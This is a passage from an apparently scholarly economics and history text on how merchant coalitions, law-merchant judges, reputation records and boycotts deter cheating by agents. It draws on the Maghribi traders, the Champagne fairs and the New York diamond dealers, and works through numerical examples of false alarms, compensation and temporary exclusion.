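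The critics also argue that much of the legal activity is missing from the Geniza, because people put Hebrew writing there while Muslim courts kept their records in Arabic script. Greif replies that legal records are still the largest group of Geniza documents, that Jews still brought most civil cases to Jewish courts, and that many Arabic papers also survive. His reply makes a large bias less likely but doesn't establish its size.

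### How many merchants have to take part

Edwards and Ogilvie say a coalition exists only if news of cheating reaches all Maghribi traders quickly and accurately and the entire group acts on it. None of the five letters comes close to showing this. The critics also doubt that the group could have met this standard, because two brothers in Algeria once wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died.

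Greif replies that merchants only needed to be able to find out about a man before they hired him, and the model supports him on this point. In the previous section's worked example, merchants could still afford honest agents when half of them never heard about a cheat. Edwards and Ogilvie therefore ask for more than the theory requires. But even a partial boycott needs many merchants to turn a cheat away, and the letters offer only Nahray's silence, the associates whom Abun could not find, and the debtors who withheld money from Yahya. We can safely say that news spread between cities and that some people withdrew from men they thought dishonest, but no letter shows the whole group doing so.

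The use of outsiders raises a similar question of degree. Ibn Awkal traded Egyptian flax through Muslim as well as Jewish agents, and a Maghribi in Sicily wrote of oil that he owned jointly with Muslims and Jews. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that nobody would have trusted outsiders with goods if a boycott within the group had been the only protection against cheating. Other protections must therefore have existed, but they don't rule out a boycott among the Maghribis themselves. Under the model, merchants will use a few outsiders whenever the profit is worth the higher cost of keeping them honest.

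Greif found six Muslim agents and partners, or ten at most, in the sources that his critics Edwards and Ogilvie cite, compared with at least 550 Maghribi ones, which gives between 1.1% and 1.8%. The true share could be higher, because he counted only the examples they happened to cite. Letters to Muslims were also less likely to end up in the Geniza, since Ibn Awkal kept a scribe to write to them in Arabic script. Even so, the undercount would have to be very large for the share to reach that in Genoa, where non-Genoese sent or carried at least 18.3% of the value that went abroad through agents between 1155 and 1164.

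Most of Greif's indirect evidence comes from comparing the Maghribis with Genoa. He reasons that merchants who rely on a boycott should prefer agents who are merchants too, because other traders can withhold payments from a cheat who has capital at stake. Among the Maghribis, 71% of the traders who appear repeatedly acted as both merchant and agent, compared with 21% in Genoa. Merchants who rely on a boycott should also write to each other about other people's agents. About 15% of the content of the Maghribi letters concerns the conduct of other traders, while a historian who read thousands of letters in the archive of one Genoese family found none that told outsiders the details of a deal. But that archive dates from the sixteenth century and the Maghribi letters from the eleventh, so the two are a poor match. Edwards and Ogilvie add that Hanseatic and Dutch merchants also used friends and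 relatives to put pressure on defaulters.

By 2012 the two sides disagreed less than their tone suggested. Edwards and Ogilvie now accepted that some of the traders formed a "web of trusted business associates" that helped to enforce agreements, but insisted that it had no clear membership and did not exclude outsiders. Greif replied that he had never claimed it was exclusive and saw no difference between their view and his. They still disagreed about how much courts contributed and whether the Maghribis were unusual.

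### Two readings between the extremes

Both sides of the dispute have claimed the support of Jessica Goldberg, who knows the documents better than most participants. In her 2005 dissertation, which Greif quotes, she wrote that merchants relied more on their community than on the legal system for enforcement, particularly in dealings with agents. In *Making Reputation Work* (2011), she still held that the business community could use its power as a group, but not in the way Greif had proposed.

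She was more critical in later work, from 2012, that Bernstein quotes. There she found no evidence that the community ever excluded a full merchant or had the power to do so. Merchants occasionally threatened each other's reputations, but she considered this "a very minor plank" on top of market and legal institutions. Her book from that year, Goldberg (2012), reconstructs a business world in which traders used both gossip and the law.

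Bernstein agrees that nobody was completely shut out, but she disagrees with Goldberg about the law. Using about 200 letters available in English, she argues that reputation could have supported the trade with little or no help from public courts, and without a coalition with fixed members and a duty to punish. Her explanation relies on what network theorists call a *small world*. In such a network, people within each cluster know each other well and a few have contacts in other clusters, so a short chain of acquaintances links almost any two members.

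Merchants in the same city met constantly and could easily pick up local gossip. A few large merchants in each city wrote regularly to their counterparts abroad. A trader in Tunisia who wanted to know about someone in Fustat could ask one of the Tahertis, a leading Tunisian family, who could ask Nahray. Nobody had to keep merchants across the entire Mediterranean informed about every agent. According to Bernstein, in two-thirds of the formal friendships the two men also had at least one partnership together. An agent who cheated in the friendship might therefore lose his partnerships as well.

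Bernstein's account fits the five letters better than a uniform boycott does, because in each letter the person who imposes the sanction, or whose opinion the writer fears, is a big or well-connected merchant. Losing Nahray's goodwill was worse than losing that of ten minor traders. The same pattern limits what we can learn from the letters. As Bernstein acknowledges, the surviving record is too patchy to map the whole network, and we cannot assume that a small merchant in Palermo had the same protection when he dealt with a small merchant in Tunisia. Her argument shows that such a network could have sustained the trade, but it remains uncertain whether it did so without help from the courts.

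### The New York diamond dealers

Modern diamond dealers left a much clearer record of how a boycott works. Bernstein's 1992 article *Opting Out of the Legal System* describes the New York Diamond Dealers Club, whose members bought and sold valuable stones on a handshake and a few customary words. On joining, members agreed to take disputes with each other to the club's arbitrators, and the club could fine or expel a member who went to court instead.

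The arbitrators kept a case secret as long as the loser paid the award. If he did not, the club posted his name and picture in its trading hall and informed diamond exchanges in other countries. Members therefore learned of a default only after arbitrators had heard both sides, and they all received the same notice, whereas the Maghribis relied on letters from interested parties. The club also had a membership list and a removal procedure, so its ability to exclude a trader does not have to be inferred from hints in correspondence, as the Maghribis' does. Still, the dealers were not entirely independent of the state, because New York's courts can enforce an arbitration award.

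Bernstein later classed the diamond dealers among small, close-knit groups concentrated in one place. Barak Richman, a legal scholar who has studied them since, emphasises family and religious ties. A dealer who plans to pass his business on to his children has reason to be honest even in his last deal, because they will inherit his reputation. Many dealers also belonged to Orthodox Jewish communities, where a man who defaulted could lose his standing in the community as well as in the trade.

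In later work, Richman links the weakening of this system to changes in the world diamond market. These changes, including the growth of the Indian trade, have reduced the future business that New York's dealers can expect. The club can still post a defaulter's picture, but this deters a dealer less if he expects to earn little from the trade in future.

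## How news of misconduct reaches the other principals

When a New York diamond dealer refused to pay an arbitration award, his club posted his picture on the wall for every member to see. Most groups of principals have no such noticeboard, so theorists have asked how little principals need to know about each other's dealings to deter cheating.

### Distrust that spreads without records

Suppose first that nobody keeps records, and that traders meet at random without learning who their partners are. They can still rely on the spreading punishment described earlier, in which anyone who meets a cheat starts cheating everybody, until the harm reaches the first cheat. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) credit Kandori, and Glenn Ellison in 1994, with showing that this threat can keep such traders honest.

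A rough calculation shows how strong this threat is. Suppose 100 traders pair off at random in each round. Two honest traders earn 1 each, two cheats earn nothing, and a trader who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1. After one trader cheats, the number of cheats nearly doubles each round at first, reaching half the population after six rounds and almost everyone after nine. With a discount factor of 0.9, honest trade for ever is worth 10, while a trader who starts cheating and never stops can expect to earn 4.8 times the payoff from cheating one honest partner. He therefore stays honest if that payoff is less than about 2.1. Among 10,000 traders, cheating takes 13 rounds to reach half of them, and the limit falls to 1.35.

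The threat of a collapse in trust also depends on victims cheating their next partners. A victim gains by doing this because the next partner probably still trusts him, but he also speeds up a collapse that will hurt him later. If the gain is small, he may prefer to stay honest, which weakens the threat.

The larger problem is that mistaking an honest delivery for cheating has the same effect as actual cheating. If traders make this mistake with one honest delivery in a thousand, a population of 100 will make it about once every ten rounds, and the first mistake ends nearly all honest trade within another nine. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) reports that Kandori himself considered the system "brittle". The system also punishes everyone for one person's cheating, while the cheat escapes punishment for several rounds.

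### A judge who keeps a list

In a large enough market, a trader who cheats may never suffer for it. Milgrom and colleagues model the extreme case as two endless lines of traders moving past each other, so that no two traders meet twice and nothing a trader does can affect his later partners. Without any source of information, everyone cheats at every meeting. They then add a record-keeper, the "law merchant", who judges disputes but cannot force anyone to pay. Each round of trade now has six steps.

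1. Before trading, each trader can pay the judge a fee to find out whether his partner has an unpaid judgment.
2. The two trade, and each is either honest or cheats.
3. A trader can complain to the judge, at a cost, but only if he made the enquiry in the first step.
4. The judge, who always discovers the truth, awards damages to a trader who was honest and whose partner cheated.
5. The cheat decides whether to pay.
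6. If he does not pay, the judge lists the judgment and tells anyone who later enquires about him.

Each step costs somebody something, so each needs its own incentive. We can check these incentives with the most demanding of the article's three examples. Honest trade brings 1 and cheating an honest partner brings 7. An enquiry costs a third of the profit from an honest trade, and a complaint costs 3. A defendant who pays damages loses twice what the victim receives, perhaps because he has to sell land to raise the money. In the article, these figures can support honest trade if δ is at least 0.9. Suppose δ is 0.95 and the judge awards damages of 5, which cost the defendant 10.

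| Step | If the trader does his part | If he does not |
|---|---|---|
| Enquire before trading | Earns 0.67 after the fee | Earns nothing, because his partner will not trade honestly with him |
| Trade honestly | Earns 1 | Earns 7 and then pays 10 |
| Complain about a cheat | Receives 5 and spends 3 | Receives nothing |
| Pay the judgment | Loses 10 but keeps future trade worth 12.7 | Keeps his money but never trades again |
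| Refuse a listed partner | Earns nothing | Loses money, because the partner cheats him |

Getting traders to enquire is the hardest step, because enquiring helps deter cheating against other people and no later partner would find out if a trader skipped it. The law merchant system solves this by letting a trader complain only if he enquired. A trader who skips the enquiry to save the fee has no protection, and his partner, knowing this, cheats him.

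Traders refuse a listed partner because he has no future business left to protect. Employers in Greif's model refuse a known cheat for the same reason, though in that model a high enough wage would keep the cheat honest.

The size of the judgment matters most. If it costs a defendant less than 6 here, he does better by cheating and paying it. The victim would also receive less than her complaint costs, because half of every payment is lost. If it costs him more than 12.7, he would rather give up the trade than pay. The victim can foresee this and does not complain, so a harsher penalty can keep the judge from hearing of the cheating.

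If all these conditions hold, nobody cheats, and traders pay only the enquiry fee. This result depends on a judge who never makes a mistake. Milgrom and colleagues argue that any system of boycotts must involve some cost like this, and that one central list is probably cheaper than tracing each partner's previous partners.

### When the judge takes bribes

Reporting through a judge also depends on the judge's honesty, since he could threaten to report an unpaid judgment against a merchant who has none. Suppose he demands a bribe before a trade and the merchant cannot tell anyone else. The merchant expects that if he pays once, the judge will return before every later trade and demand everything the merchant could earn from it, which would make a clean record worthless. If the merchant refuses, he misses only one round of trade, and the judge loses that round's enquiry fee. A judge who expects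 refusals has no reason to make the threat.

This works only if merchants are slightly more patient than they need to be with an honest judge. A merchant who pays the bribe has no future profits to protect, so he cheats his next partner and gains 7. With the example's δ of 0.95, he still does better to refuse. At 0.9, the minimum with an honest judge, he would pay a bribe of up to 0.67 and then cheat. Preventing that takes a δ of about 0.91.

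A cheat could instead bribe the judge to hide a real judgment against him. Milgrom and colleagues think this is the harder problem, and they leave it unsolved. With a clean report, the cheat can rob his next partner, earn 6.67 after the enquiry fee and give the judge a share. Extortion drives away a paying customer, but a bribe benefits both the judge and the cheat, and the merchant who will lose by it doesn't know about it. Any record-keeper who earns money from the people on the list faces the same temptation.

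### Who enforced contracts at the Champagne fairs

The model draws on the fairs of Champagne, held six times a year in four towns, which were the centre of European trade for much of the thirteenth century. Merchants there often promised to deliver goods or money later. By the time a buyer discovered that the goods were poor, the seller might be in Italy. Milgrom and colleagues argue that judges at the fairs could still make the seller pay because he wanted to return to the fairs.

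Edwards and Ogilvie, who also dispute Greif's account of the Maghribis, reject this history. In *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (2011), they argue that the fairs had many public judges but no private ones. The counts of Champagne ran four tiers of courts. They also appointed fair-wardens, who first appear in the records in 1174 and held court throughout each fair by the 1220s at the latest. By the 1260s the wardens could fine and imprison merchants and confiscate their goods. Merchants could appeal to higher courts, as a Genoese merchant did in 1306 after the wardens dismissed his claim against another Italian.

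Towns and the church also ran courts, and foreign merchants chose to use them. At Provins, one priory had jurisdiction for the first week of the autumn fair, and its court was so busy that it usually sat until midnight on the last day. Edwards and Ogilvie also find no evidence that these courts applied a private code written by merchants. Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, goes further and calls such a code a myth, arguing that medieval trade left little room for a specialised law and that merchants had little need of one.

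The 1990 article already contains part of a reply. It allows that the judge might be a local official and that the local lord could appoint him and tax the trade. Its argument requires only that the judge cannot seize the goods of a merchant who has left. Edwards and Ogilvie do not deny that reputation played some part, and their explanation of why debtors paid before about 1260 resembles the model's payment step. In their account, a debtor who had left Champagne could escape the courts only by never coming back, which meant giving up profits he could not earn elsewhere.

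After 1260 the wardens could also pursue absent debtors by writing to the authorities where a debtor was living. After at least three letters, they could threaten to exclude all merchants under that jurisdiction from the fairs. The threat worked slowly and did not always succeed. London put the wardens off for seven years, from 1293 to 1300, and the Florentine authorities once answered that they were too busy.

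The objection therefore refutes the claim that private judges replaced the state at the fairs, but it is much weaker against the model's reasoning about merchants who had gone home. The fairs offer little support for the enquiry step, since merchants there did not have to enquire about each other, as Milgrom and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that controlling who could enter served the same purpose, because anyone inside must have paid the judgments against him.

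The state also affected how much a merchant lost if he could not return to the fairs, and exclusion is a weaker threat when there is less trade to lose. Champagne came under the French crown in 1285, and in January 1297 royal officials arrested the Flemish merchants at one of the fairs and sold their goods. Tax revenue from the other five fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9.

### What a record has to show

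The law merchant tells an enquirer only whether a trader has an unpaid judgment, which is much less than a full history. But unlike many fuller records, this one does not penalize a merchant for turning away a partner with an unpaid judgment, because the judge makes awards only to traders who were honest themselves.

Theorists call a record that shows only what a person did, without what his partners did, a *first-order record*. Someone reading it cannot tell punishment from robbery, so a trader will treat a cheat and an honest partner differently only if he gives up less by being honest with one than with the other. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei 2024) cites a 2021 study by Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, among others, for the finding that in very large populations, first-order records can support cooperation if people give up less by cooperating with a cooperator than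 with a cheat, but not if they give up more. A record-keeper who is unsure which case applies has good reason to note the circumstances of each refusal to deal.

Pei studies what happens when people can influence their records. In his model, each player sees the report on his latest action and can erase it before anyone else sees it, but he cannot invent a good one. Future partners see the reports that remain, but not how often he has played or when. Pei compares this to the review site Yelp, which shows a restaurant's ratings but not how many people have eaten there, so readers can't tell when the owner has paid a customer to withdraw a bad review.

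Pei proves that good reports are not enough to sustain cooperation among players with long careers who can erase bad reports, as long as cheating is always the better choice in a single dealing. This holds even though a player can collect many good reports only by cooperating many times. Because he can erase any report that would hurt him, his prospects never get worse, so he cooperates only if his prospects then improve enough to make up for what he gave up. But they can improve only so far. Once he is near that limit, another good report would help him too little, and he cheats from then on. The longer his career, the larger the share of it he spends cheating.

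Pei's proof gives an upper bound on how often players are honest. Suppose that two honest players get 1 each, a player who cheats an honest partner gets 2, the cheated partner loses 1, and two players who cheat each other get nothing. Suppose also that players value the next round 10% less than the current one, apart from the chance that their career ends before it. Players are then honest at most about 25% of the time if their careers average 100 rounds, and at most 2.7% of the time if they average 1,000. Longer careers make honesty rarer here, although in most repeated games a longer future makes it easier to sustain.

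Players with careers of intermediate length can sustain some cooperation if they give up less by cooperating with a partner who cheats than with one who cooperates. Pei constructs a case in which players who have never cooperated act as juniors and the rest act as seniors. Seniors cheat everyone, while juniors cooperate with seniors to become seniors themselves. If careers are too long, there are too many seniors and too few juniors for them to exploit, so becoming a senior is no longer worth cooperating with someone who cheats.

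The theorem also holds if erasing a report costs a little, such as a 10-dollar gift card for an unhappy customer. It no longer applies if the record shows every dealing, including those that nobody commented on. A captain with twenty voyages and three good reports would then have to explain the other seventeen. Such a log stops an agent from hiding a bad voyage behind a record that looks unchanged, though it does not guarantee honesty. Principals could achieve the same by reporting directly to the record-keeper, as long as the agent cannot pay them to withdraw their reports.

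In online markets, some bad news does not reach other buyers. Pei cites a 2015 eBay study by Nosko and Tadelis, which found that only 0.07% of reviews were negative, although a survey found that a much larger share of buyers were dissatisfied and had complained to customer service. Tadelis later reported that sellers seriously distorted the ratings by bribing and harassing buyers who left negative reviews.

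### Why principals stay silent

A boycott can still work when many cheated merchants don't report, as long as agents cannot predict which ones will. In the earlier example with 100 merchants and 150 agents, suppose every cheated merchant dismisses her agent, but only half of them, at random, tell the others. The honesty wage then rises from 1.56 to 1.95. If only a quarter report, it rises to 2.46. Merchants can afford to pay 3, so they can keep hiring as long as at least about 12% report. These figures follow from the same three equations and assume that each report reaches everyone.

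Agents can often predict who will keep quiet. A merchant who is about to leave the trade has no reason to spend time on a complaint, and an agent who knows this can steal from her with little risk. The average rate of reporting may then look high enough to deter theft while some principals have no protection.

A victim may stay silent because a complaint takes effort and does not bring her money back. Other principals get most of the benefit from her warning, and if they are also her competitors, she may gain when the agent robs one of them next. Jurca and Faltings (2007), in *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, note that people may treat what they have learned about a provider as a valuable asset and see no reason to share it freely. But a 2002 study they cite, by Resnick and Zeckhauser, found that eBay users left feedback on more than half of transactions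 without being paid to. Together with the tiny share of negative reviews, this suggests that getting people to write something is easier than getting them to report bad news.

Damages give a victim a reason to complain, but they also allow a cheat to buy her silence. In the law merchant example, she receives 5 in damages and spends 3 on her complaint, so she gains 2 by going to the judge. The cheat can privately offer her slightly more than 2. Even if he must pay twice what she receives, as he does with damages, the settlement costs him little more than 4, while cheating gained him 6 compared with honest trade. He also keeps a clean record. Milgrom and colleagues do not model private settlements, but with their figures the judge could prevent this one by raising damages to 6. The victim would then want at least 3, which would cost the cheat 6, his whole gain. If she complained, the judgment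 would cost him 12, and he would pay it because his future trade is worth 12.7.

A record-keeper could also pay principals for honest reports. Jurca and Faltings explain that this works well when every customer gets the same service. If a web service runs the same program for everyone, one customer's bad experience makes it more likely that others had one too. The record-keeper can therefore compare each customer's report with other customers' reports and set her payment so that she expects to earn the most by telling the truth, if the others do too.

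The formula may fail when an agent decides separately how to treat each principal. A barber can take care over one customer and rush the next, so the first customer's praise is weak evidence of whether the second is telling the truth. Similarly, if an agent robs one merchant in ten, the victim's honest report would differ from the other nine merchants' reports, and a scheme that rewards agreement could pay her less for it than for a lie.

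Jurca and Faltings propose a different arrangement for markets with repeat customers. After each job, the provider can admit that something went wrong and refund the customer. The record-keeper asks the customer for a report only if the provider claims that the service was good. If her report contradicts his, one of them must be lying, so he gets a negative report and she pays a small fine. In the best outcome, the provider always tries hard and admits any failures, because otherwise he would lose an unhappy customer's future business.

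In a worse outcome, a customer with no good alternative may put up with occasional cheating and keep quiet to avoid the fine. Jurca and Faltings show that two things limit how much cheating goes unreported. Better alternatives force the provider to cheat less if he wants to keep his customers. A customer can also report every failure and pay the fine each time, which convinces the provider that she will never keep quiet and that he does better to serve her honestly. She will do this only if the fines cost her less than the cheating she would otherwise accept, so she is less likely to do it when the fine is large or the provider is slow to learn.

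### Why principals may lie

Harbord's compensation rule lets a merchant collect 3.44 by falsely accusing an honest agent. She could extort the same sum without the rule if a record-keeper listed every agent a merchant accused, because an employed agent, guilty or not, would pay that much to stay off the list. A competing merchant might accuse him without asking for money, to keep him from working for her rivals.

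Milgrom and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the judge always discovers the truth. A false complaint then costs the accuser 3 and brings her nothing. The charge discourages liars, but also discourages victims whose losses are small or who doubt that the judge will believe them. The fine proposed by Jurca and Faltings has the same drawback. A record-keeper who cannot tell true accusations from false ones has to charge for both, and a charge high enough to stop a blackmailer who hopes for 3.44 may also silence a merchant who has lost less than that.

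## Punishing the innocent by mistake

Merchants can also wrong an honest agent without lying. If pirates take a cargo and no one else sees it happen, the agent's letter reporting the loss looks just like one from an agent who sold the goods and kept the money. A merchant who never forgives such a loss will eventually dismiss an innocent agent, and a boycott will then end his career.

Suppose merchants wrongly judge an honest agent to be a cheat on 2% of his ventures. His chance of avoiding exclusion for 50 ventures is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so by then the merchants have excluded about 64% of honest agents. In the earlier example with 100 merchants and 150 agents, they exclude about two innocent agents each season. Unless newcomers join the trade, the 50 spare agents are gone after about 25 seasons.

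Agents who foresee such a shortage are harder to keep honest long before it arrives. Harbord analyzes the case with equal numbers of agents and merchants. If nobody can replace an excluded agent, the first mistake ends trade for everyone, so each agent's future depends on the luck of all the others. His formulas give an honesty wage of 0.59 if newcomers replace excluded agents and 4.40 if they don't, assuming 100 merchants, 100 agents, a 2% chance of a mistake, a δ of 0.9, a gain of 5 from stealing and no other income for agents.

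Merchants could instead forgive an agent's first few suspicious losses. If they wait for the third before excluding him, they exclude 8% of honest agents within 50 ventures, but 76% within 200. This rule also lets an agent with a clean record steal twice and keep his place.

In *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) find the same conflict in a large population whose members meet at random. In their model, each player's record counts how often he has cheated, but it sometimes includes an honest act by mistake. Two players cooperate only if both their counts are below a set limit. If careers are long enough, almost everyone reaches the limit, however high it is. But if the limit is too high, a player with a low count can cheat safely until he comes close to it.

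Even the best limit on marks leaves many players in bad standing. In one of the article's examples, a player gains 0.5 by cheating an honest partner and loses 2.5 if his partner cheats him. As careers become long and mistakes rare, at most about 71% of players cooperate. This is because the article uses a first-order record, in which refusing to cooperate with a cheat also adds a mark. A player one mark from losing his good standing will punish a cheat only if that standing isn't too valuable, and it is less valuable when many others have lost theirs.

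Merchants may also hesitate to punish if they realize that, when the threat works and no agent cheats, every agent they flag is innocent. But if they let flagged agents off, agents can cheat safely. When some agents cheat, the share of flagged agents who are innocent rises as cheats become rarer. Suppose merchants flag 60% of cheats and 5% of honest agents. Then 43% of flagged agents are innocent if one agent in ten is a cheat, and 89% are innocent if one in a hundred is.

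### What deterrence costs an honest agent

Let p be the false alarm rate, which is the probability that merchants flag an honest agent in a given season, and let q be the detection rate, the probability that they flag a cheat. Cheating brings a gain g, and punishment costs the agent L. An honest agent expects to lose pL each season and a cheat expects to lose qL, so honesty pays if

g ≤ (q − p)L.

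The lightest punishment that deters cheating is therefore g/(q − p). Since an honest agent suffers it with probability p, his expected loss per season is at least

pg / (q − p).

The table shows this loss for a gain of 4. Its figures and those for pooled reports below are calculated for illustration and do not come from any study.

| False alarm rate | Detection rate | Lightest punishment that deters | Cost to an honest agent per season |
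|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 7.3 | 0.36 |
| 20% | 60% | 10 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 90% | 5.7 | 1.14 |
| 40% | 60% | 20 | 8.00 |
| 0.5% | 6% | 72.7 | 0.36 |

With a detection rate of 60%, raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 20% makes honest agents lose more than five times as much to the punishment needed to deter cheating. At a false alarm rate of 40%, they lose twice what a cheat would gain. Catching more cheats also reduces this loss, but in the table, raising detection from 60% to 90% reduces it less than cutting false alarms back to 5%.

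The cost depends only on the ratio of q to p, which is why the first and last rows give the same figure. Merchants who punish only on very strong evidence can therefore miss most cheats and still deter cheating, if the punishment is severe enough. But a boycott can cost an agent no more than his place in the trade is worth. In the law merchant example, a trader would give up the trade rather than pay more than 12.7, so the merchants could not enforce a punishment of 72.7.

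False alarms also raise the wage that merchants have to pay. In the earlier example, the honesty wage under a boycott was 1.56 when merchants caught every cheat and never blamed an honest agent. If they catch 60% of cheats and exclude 5% of honest agents each season, it rises to 2.12. With a false alarm rate of 20% it is 2.91, close to the 3 that a merchant can afford, and with 25% nobody hires an agent. These figures assume that newcomers replace excluded agents and that an honest agent's chance of finding work stays the same. Merchants pay for their own mistakes because the higher wage compensates agents on average for the risk of a false alarm, but it does little for an agent who loses his career after one season.

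### Waiting for a second report

Merchants who share their suspicions can make fewer mistakes. Suppose an agent works for five merchants, and each independently flags him in 60% of the seasons when he cheats her and 5% of the seasons when he doesn't. All five drop him if at least two flag him in the same season. They drop an honest agent in only 2.3% of seasons, and their chance of catching an agent who cheats all five rises to 91%.

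An agent who cheats only one of the five merchants is much safer. The others have no reason to suspect him, so the second flag can only be a false alarm, and the chance that they drop him is only 12%. In the table below, each theft brings him 4 and losing all five merchants costs him 22.5, which is just enough to deter him from robbing everyone.

| Merchants he robs | Gain | Chance that they drop him | Expected loss from cheating |
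|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12% | 2.1 |
| 2 | 8 | 43% | 9.2 |
| 3 | 12 | 68% | 14.7 |
| 4 | 16 | 83% | 18.1 |
| 5 | 20 | 91% | 20.0 |

A dishonest agent profits only if he steals from a single merchant at a time. He can therefore rob one merchant this season and another the next, and a rule meant to protect honest agents from one merchant's mistake also protects him.

This rule deters single thefts only if the agent's relationships with the five merchants are worth at least 42.4 to it in total, or about 8.5 each. If each merchant acted only on her own suspicion, 7.3 each would be enough, but an honest agent would lose 1.8 a season instead of 0.96. Combining the rules works better when relationships are worth less. Under the combined rule, each merchant leaves on her own suspicion, and the others follow only if there is a second flag. This deters both single and multiple thefts as long as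 each relationship is worth at least 4.9 to the agent, and an honest agent loses about 1.5 a season.

The merchants can also add up flags over a longer time. Suppose they meet every ten seasons and drop any agent who has collected at least six of the 50 possible flags. An honest agent then has a 3.8% chance of being dropped, and one who has robbed a single merchant every season has an 89% chance. If the merchants instead applied the two-flag rule every season, they would drop 20% of honest agents and 71% of these thieves over the same ten seasons.

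Partners sometimes do better when news reaches them more slowly. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, showed that when partners see each other's actions perfectly, shortening the delay before reports arrive has the same effect as lowering the interest rate. When their information is noisy, the two changes have different effects, and partners can gain by receiving reports in batches, because an honest partner then risks punishment only if the whole batch looks bad.

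Waiting has its own drawbacks. The thief keeps stealing until the meeting, and an agent who steals only occasionally is unlikely to reach six flags. The merchants also have to keep the count secret, because an agent who knows he has no flags after eight seasons can steal in the ninth and tenth with little risk.

All these figures assume that the merchants make their mistakes independently. But if a glut lowers the price of pepper, they may all suspect the agent at once. If their false alarms always coincided, a second flag would add no information and the false alarm rate would stay at 5%. Merchants can avoid some of these mistakes by exchanging prices as well as suspicions. If other agents in the port reported the same low price, theft is a less likely explanation, unless the agents agreed on what to report.

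### Exclusion for a limited time

Merchants can also reduce the harm of a mistake by letting an excluded agent return. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) gives the standard model of temporary punishment, in which a cartel polices itself. Its members agree to produce little so that prices stay high, but each can secretly produce more. They see only the market price, which falls if someone cheats but also if demand is weak. When the price drops below an agreed level, they all produce as much as they would without a cartel, then return to the agreement after a fixed number of periods.

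If this threat works, nobody cheats, and weak demand causes every price war. The firms know this but still have to cut prices, because otherwise a member could cheat and blame weak demand. Harbord makes the same point about agents who report lost cargoes. Merchants would punish such an agent to preserve the incentive to be honest, even if they did not believe he had stolen anything.

We can work out how long an agent's exclusion has to last to deter cheating. Suppose he earns a premium of 2 each season when merchants hire him and nothing extra otherwise. Let the discount factor δ be 0.9, the gain from cheating 4, the false alarm rate 5% and the detection rate 60%. The punishment then has to cost him at least 7.3. Seven seasons of exclusion would be enough, since they would cost him 7.6. Permanent exclusion would cost him 12.4, which is more than necessary.

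If exclusion is limited to seven seasons, an honest agent works 20 seasons on average before a false alarm, so he spends about a quarter of his time excluded. At the start of his career, his future premiums are worth 16.2, compared with 13.8 under permanent exclusion and 20 if merchants never made mistakes. The limit therefore saves him about 40% of what he would lose to mistakes under permanent exclusion.

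Merchants who limit exclusion to seven seasons lose a margin of safety. If δ is 0.85, seven seasons no longer deter an agent, and exclusion has to last ten. At 0.8, even permanent exclusion is too weak. Merchants cannot see how patient each agent is, so a limit that deters most agents may not deter one who is deep in debt or about to retire.

Merchants also have little reason to maintain a temporary exclusion until it ends. In Greif's model, they refuse to hire a known cheat because, without a clean record to protect, he needs a higher wage to stay honest. But a cheat in the last season of his exclusion is about to get his clean record back, so he costs no more than anyone else. If merchants therefore hire him a season early, the season before becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies to it. A cartel doesn't have this problem, because a firm that expects the others to produce more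 does best by producing more itself.

A less detailed record can help. If it shows that merchants flagged an agent at some point in the past seven seasons, but not when, a merchant cannot tell whether the agent's exclusion is nearly over. He might have six seasons left, in which case he would steal from her at the usual wage. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025) cites Bhaskar and Thomas (2019) for the finding that coarse or finite records can be essential to this kind of enforcement.

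Harbord found no evidence in the historical literature that the Maghribis excluded anyone for a fixed time. He thinks they used compensation instead.

### Forgiveness after compensation

Harbord adds cargoes that disappear without proof of what happened, to see how a boycott that ends with compensation works when merchants make mistakes. An agent who steals also reports a loss, so merchants treat every such report alike. Under permanent exclusion, they dismiss the agent and never hire him again, while under compensation he pays and keeps his job, whether or not he is guilty.

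Suppose one cargo in ten disappears in the earlier example, and the agent earns no wage when it does. Harbord's conditions then give an honesty wage of 1.99, up from 1.56 when no cargoes disappear. The wage is the same whether merchants exclude agents or demand compensation, because they again set the compensation at the most an agent would pay to avoid exclusion, now 3.01. As before, an agent who steals and then pays compensation keeps only his honest wage.

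In this version, forgiveness does not weaken deterrence. It also keeps experienced agents in the trade, and an unlucky agent pays 3.01 instead of losing a career. The merchant gains too, because she receives 3.01 for one cargo in ten, an average of 0.30 a season.

Compensation for lost cargoes makes larger shipments worthwhile. Harbord lets merchants choose how much to send, and assumes that larger shipments make theft more tempting relative to the gains from trade. Merchants who rely on exclusion then send less when cargoes can disappear than when they cannot. Merchants who receive compensation send more than those who rely on exclusion, because the payment rises with the value of the lost cargo, but they still send less than would be best for merchant and agent together.

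Forgiveness preserves deterrence only if every theft shows up as a reported loss. If merchants miss some thefts, making agents return the gain is not enough to deter them. Suppose again that merchants detect 60% of thefts and flag 5% of honest agents, so that the honesty wage is 2.12. An agent who steals 5 then gets 2.88 more than he would from honest work. If he only had to return that 2.88 when caught, he would steal, because he would keep it 40% of the time. To deter him, merchants have to demand 5.24, which is more than he stole.

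A payment this large makes false accusations more tempting. To deter them, the chance of exposing a merchant who lies now has to be about half, up from 37% in the version without noise. Honest agents also need enough money to make the payment. Harbord assumes that they can pay on average, but an agent without savings who loses two cargoes in a row may face the same exclusion as a thief, while a rich thief can pay to be readmitted.

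Two of the Maghribi letters offer some evidence of boycotts that ended with payment. In one, a trader tells his correspondent that he has settled a dispute and released his agent from his debt for 100 dinars, and asks him to take note. Harbord infers that others could now deal with the agent again. In the other, a trader in a lawsuit writes that he would not have had to publicise his opponent's conduct if the man had come round. Neither letter shows that other merchants had stopped dealing with the accused or that they later resumed.

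The evidence is clearer that traders could be liable for bad luck. Joseph Lebdi suffered shipwreck and other misfortunes on a voyage to India in 1097, and merchants whose goods he had carried then brought many lawsuits against him. Another letter concerns a merchant who stopped working with an agent after a shipment of brazilwood went astray and the agent did not compensate him.

### Agreeing on what counts as cheating

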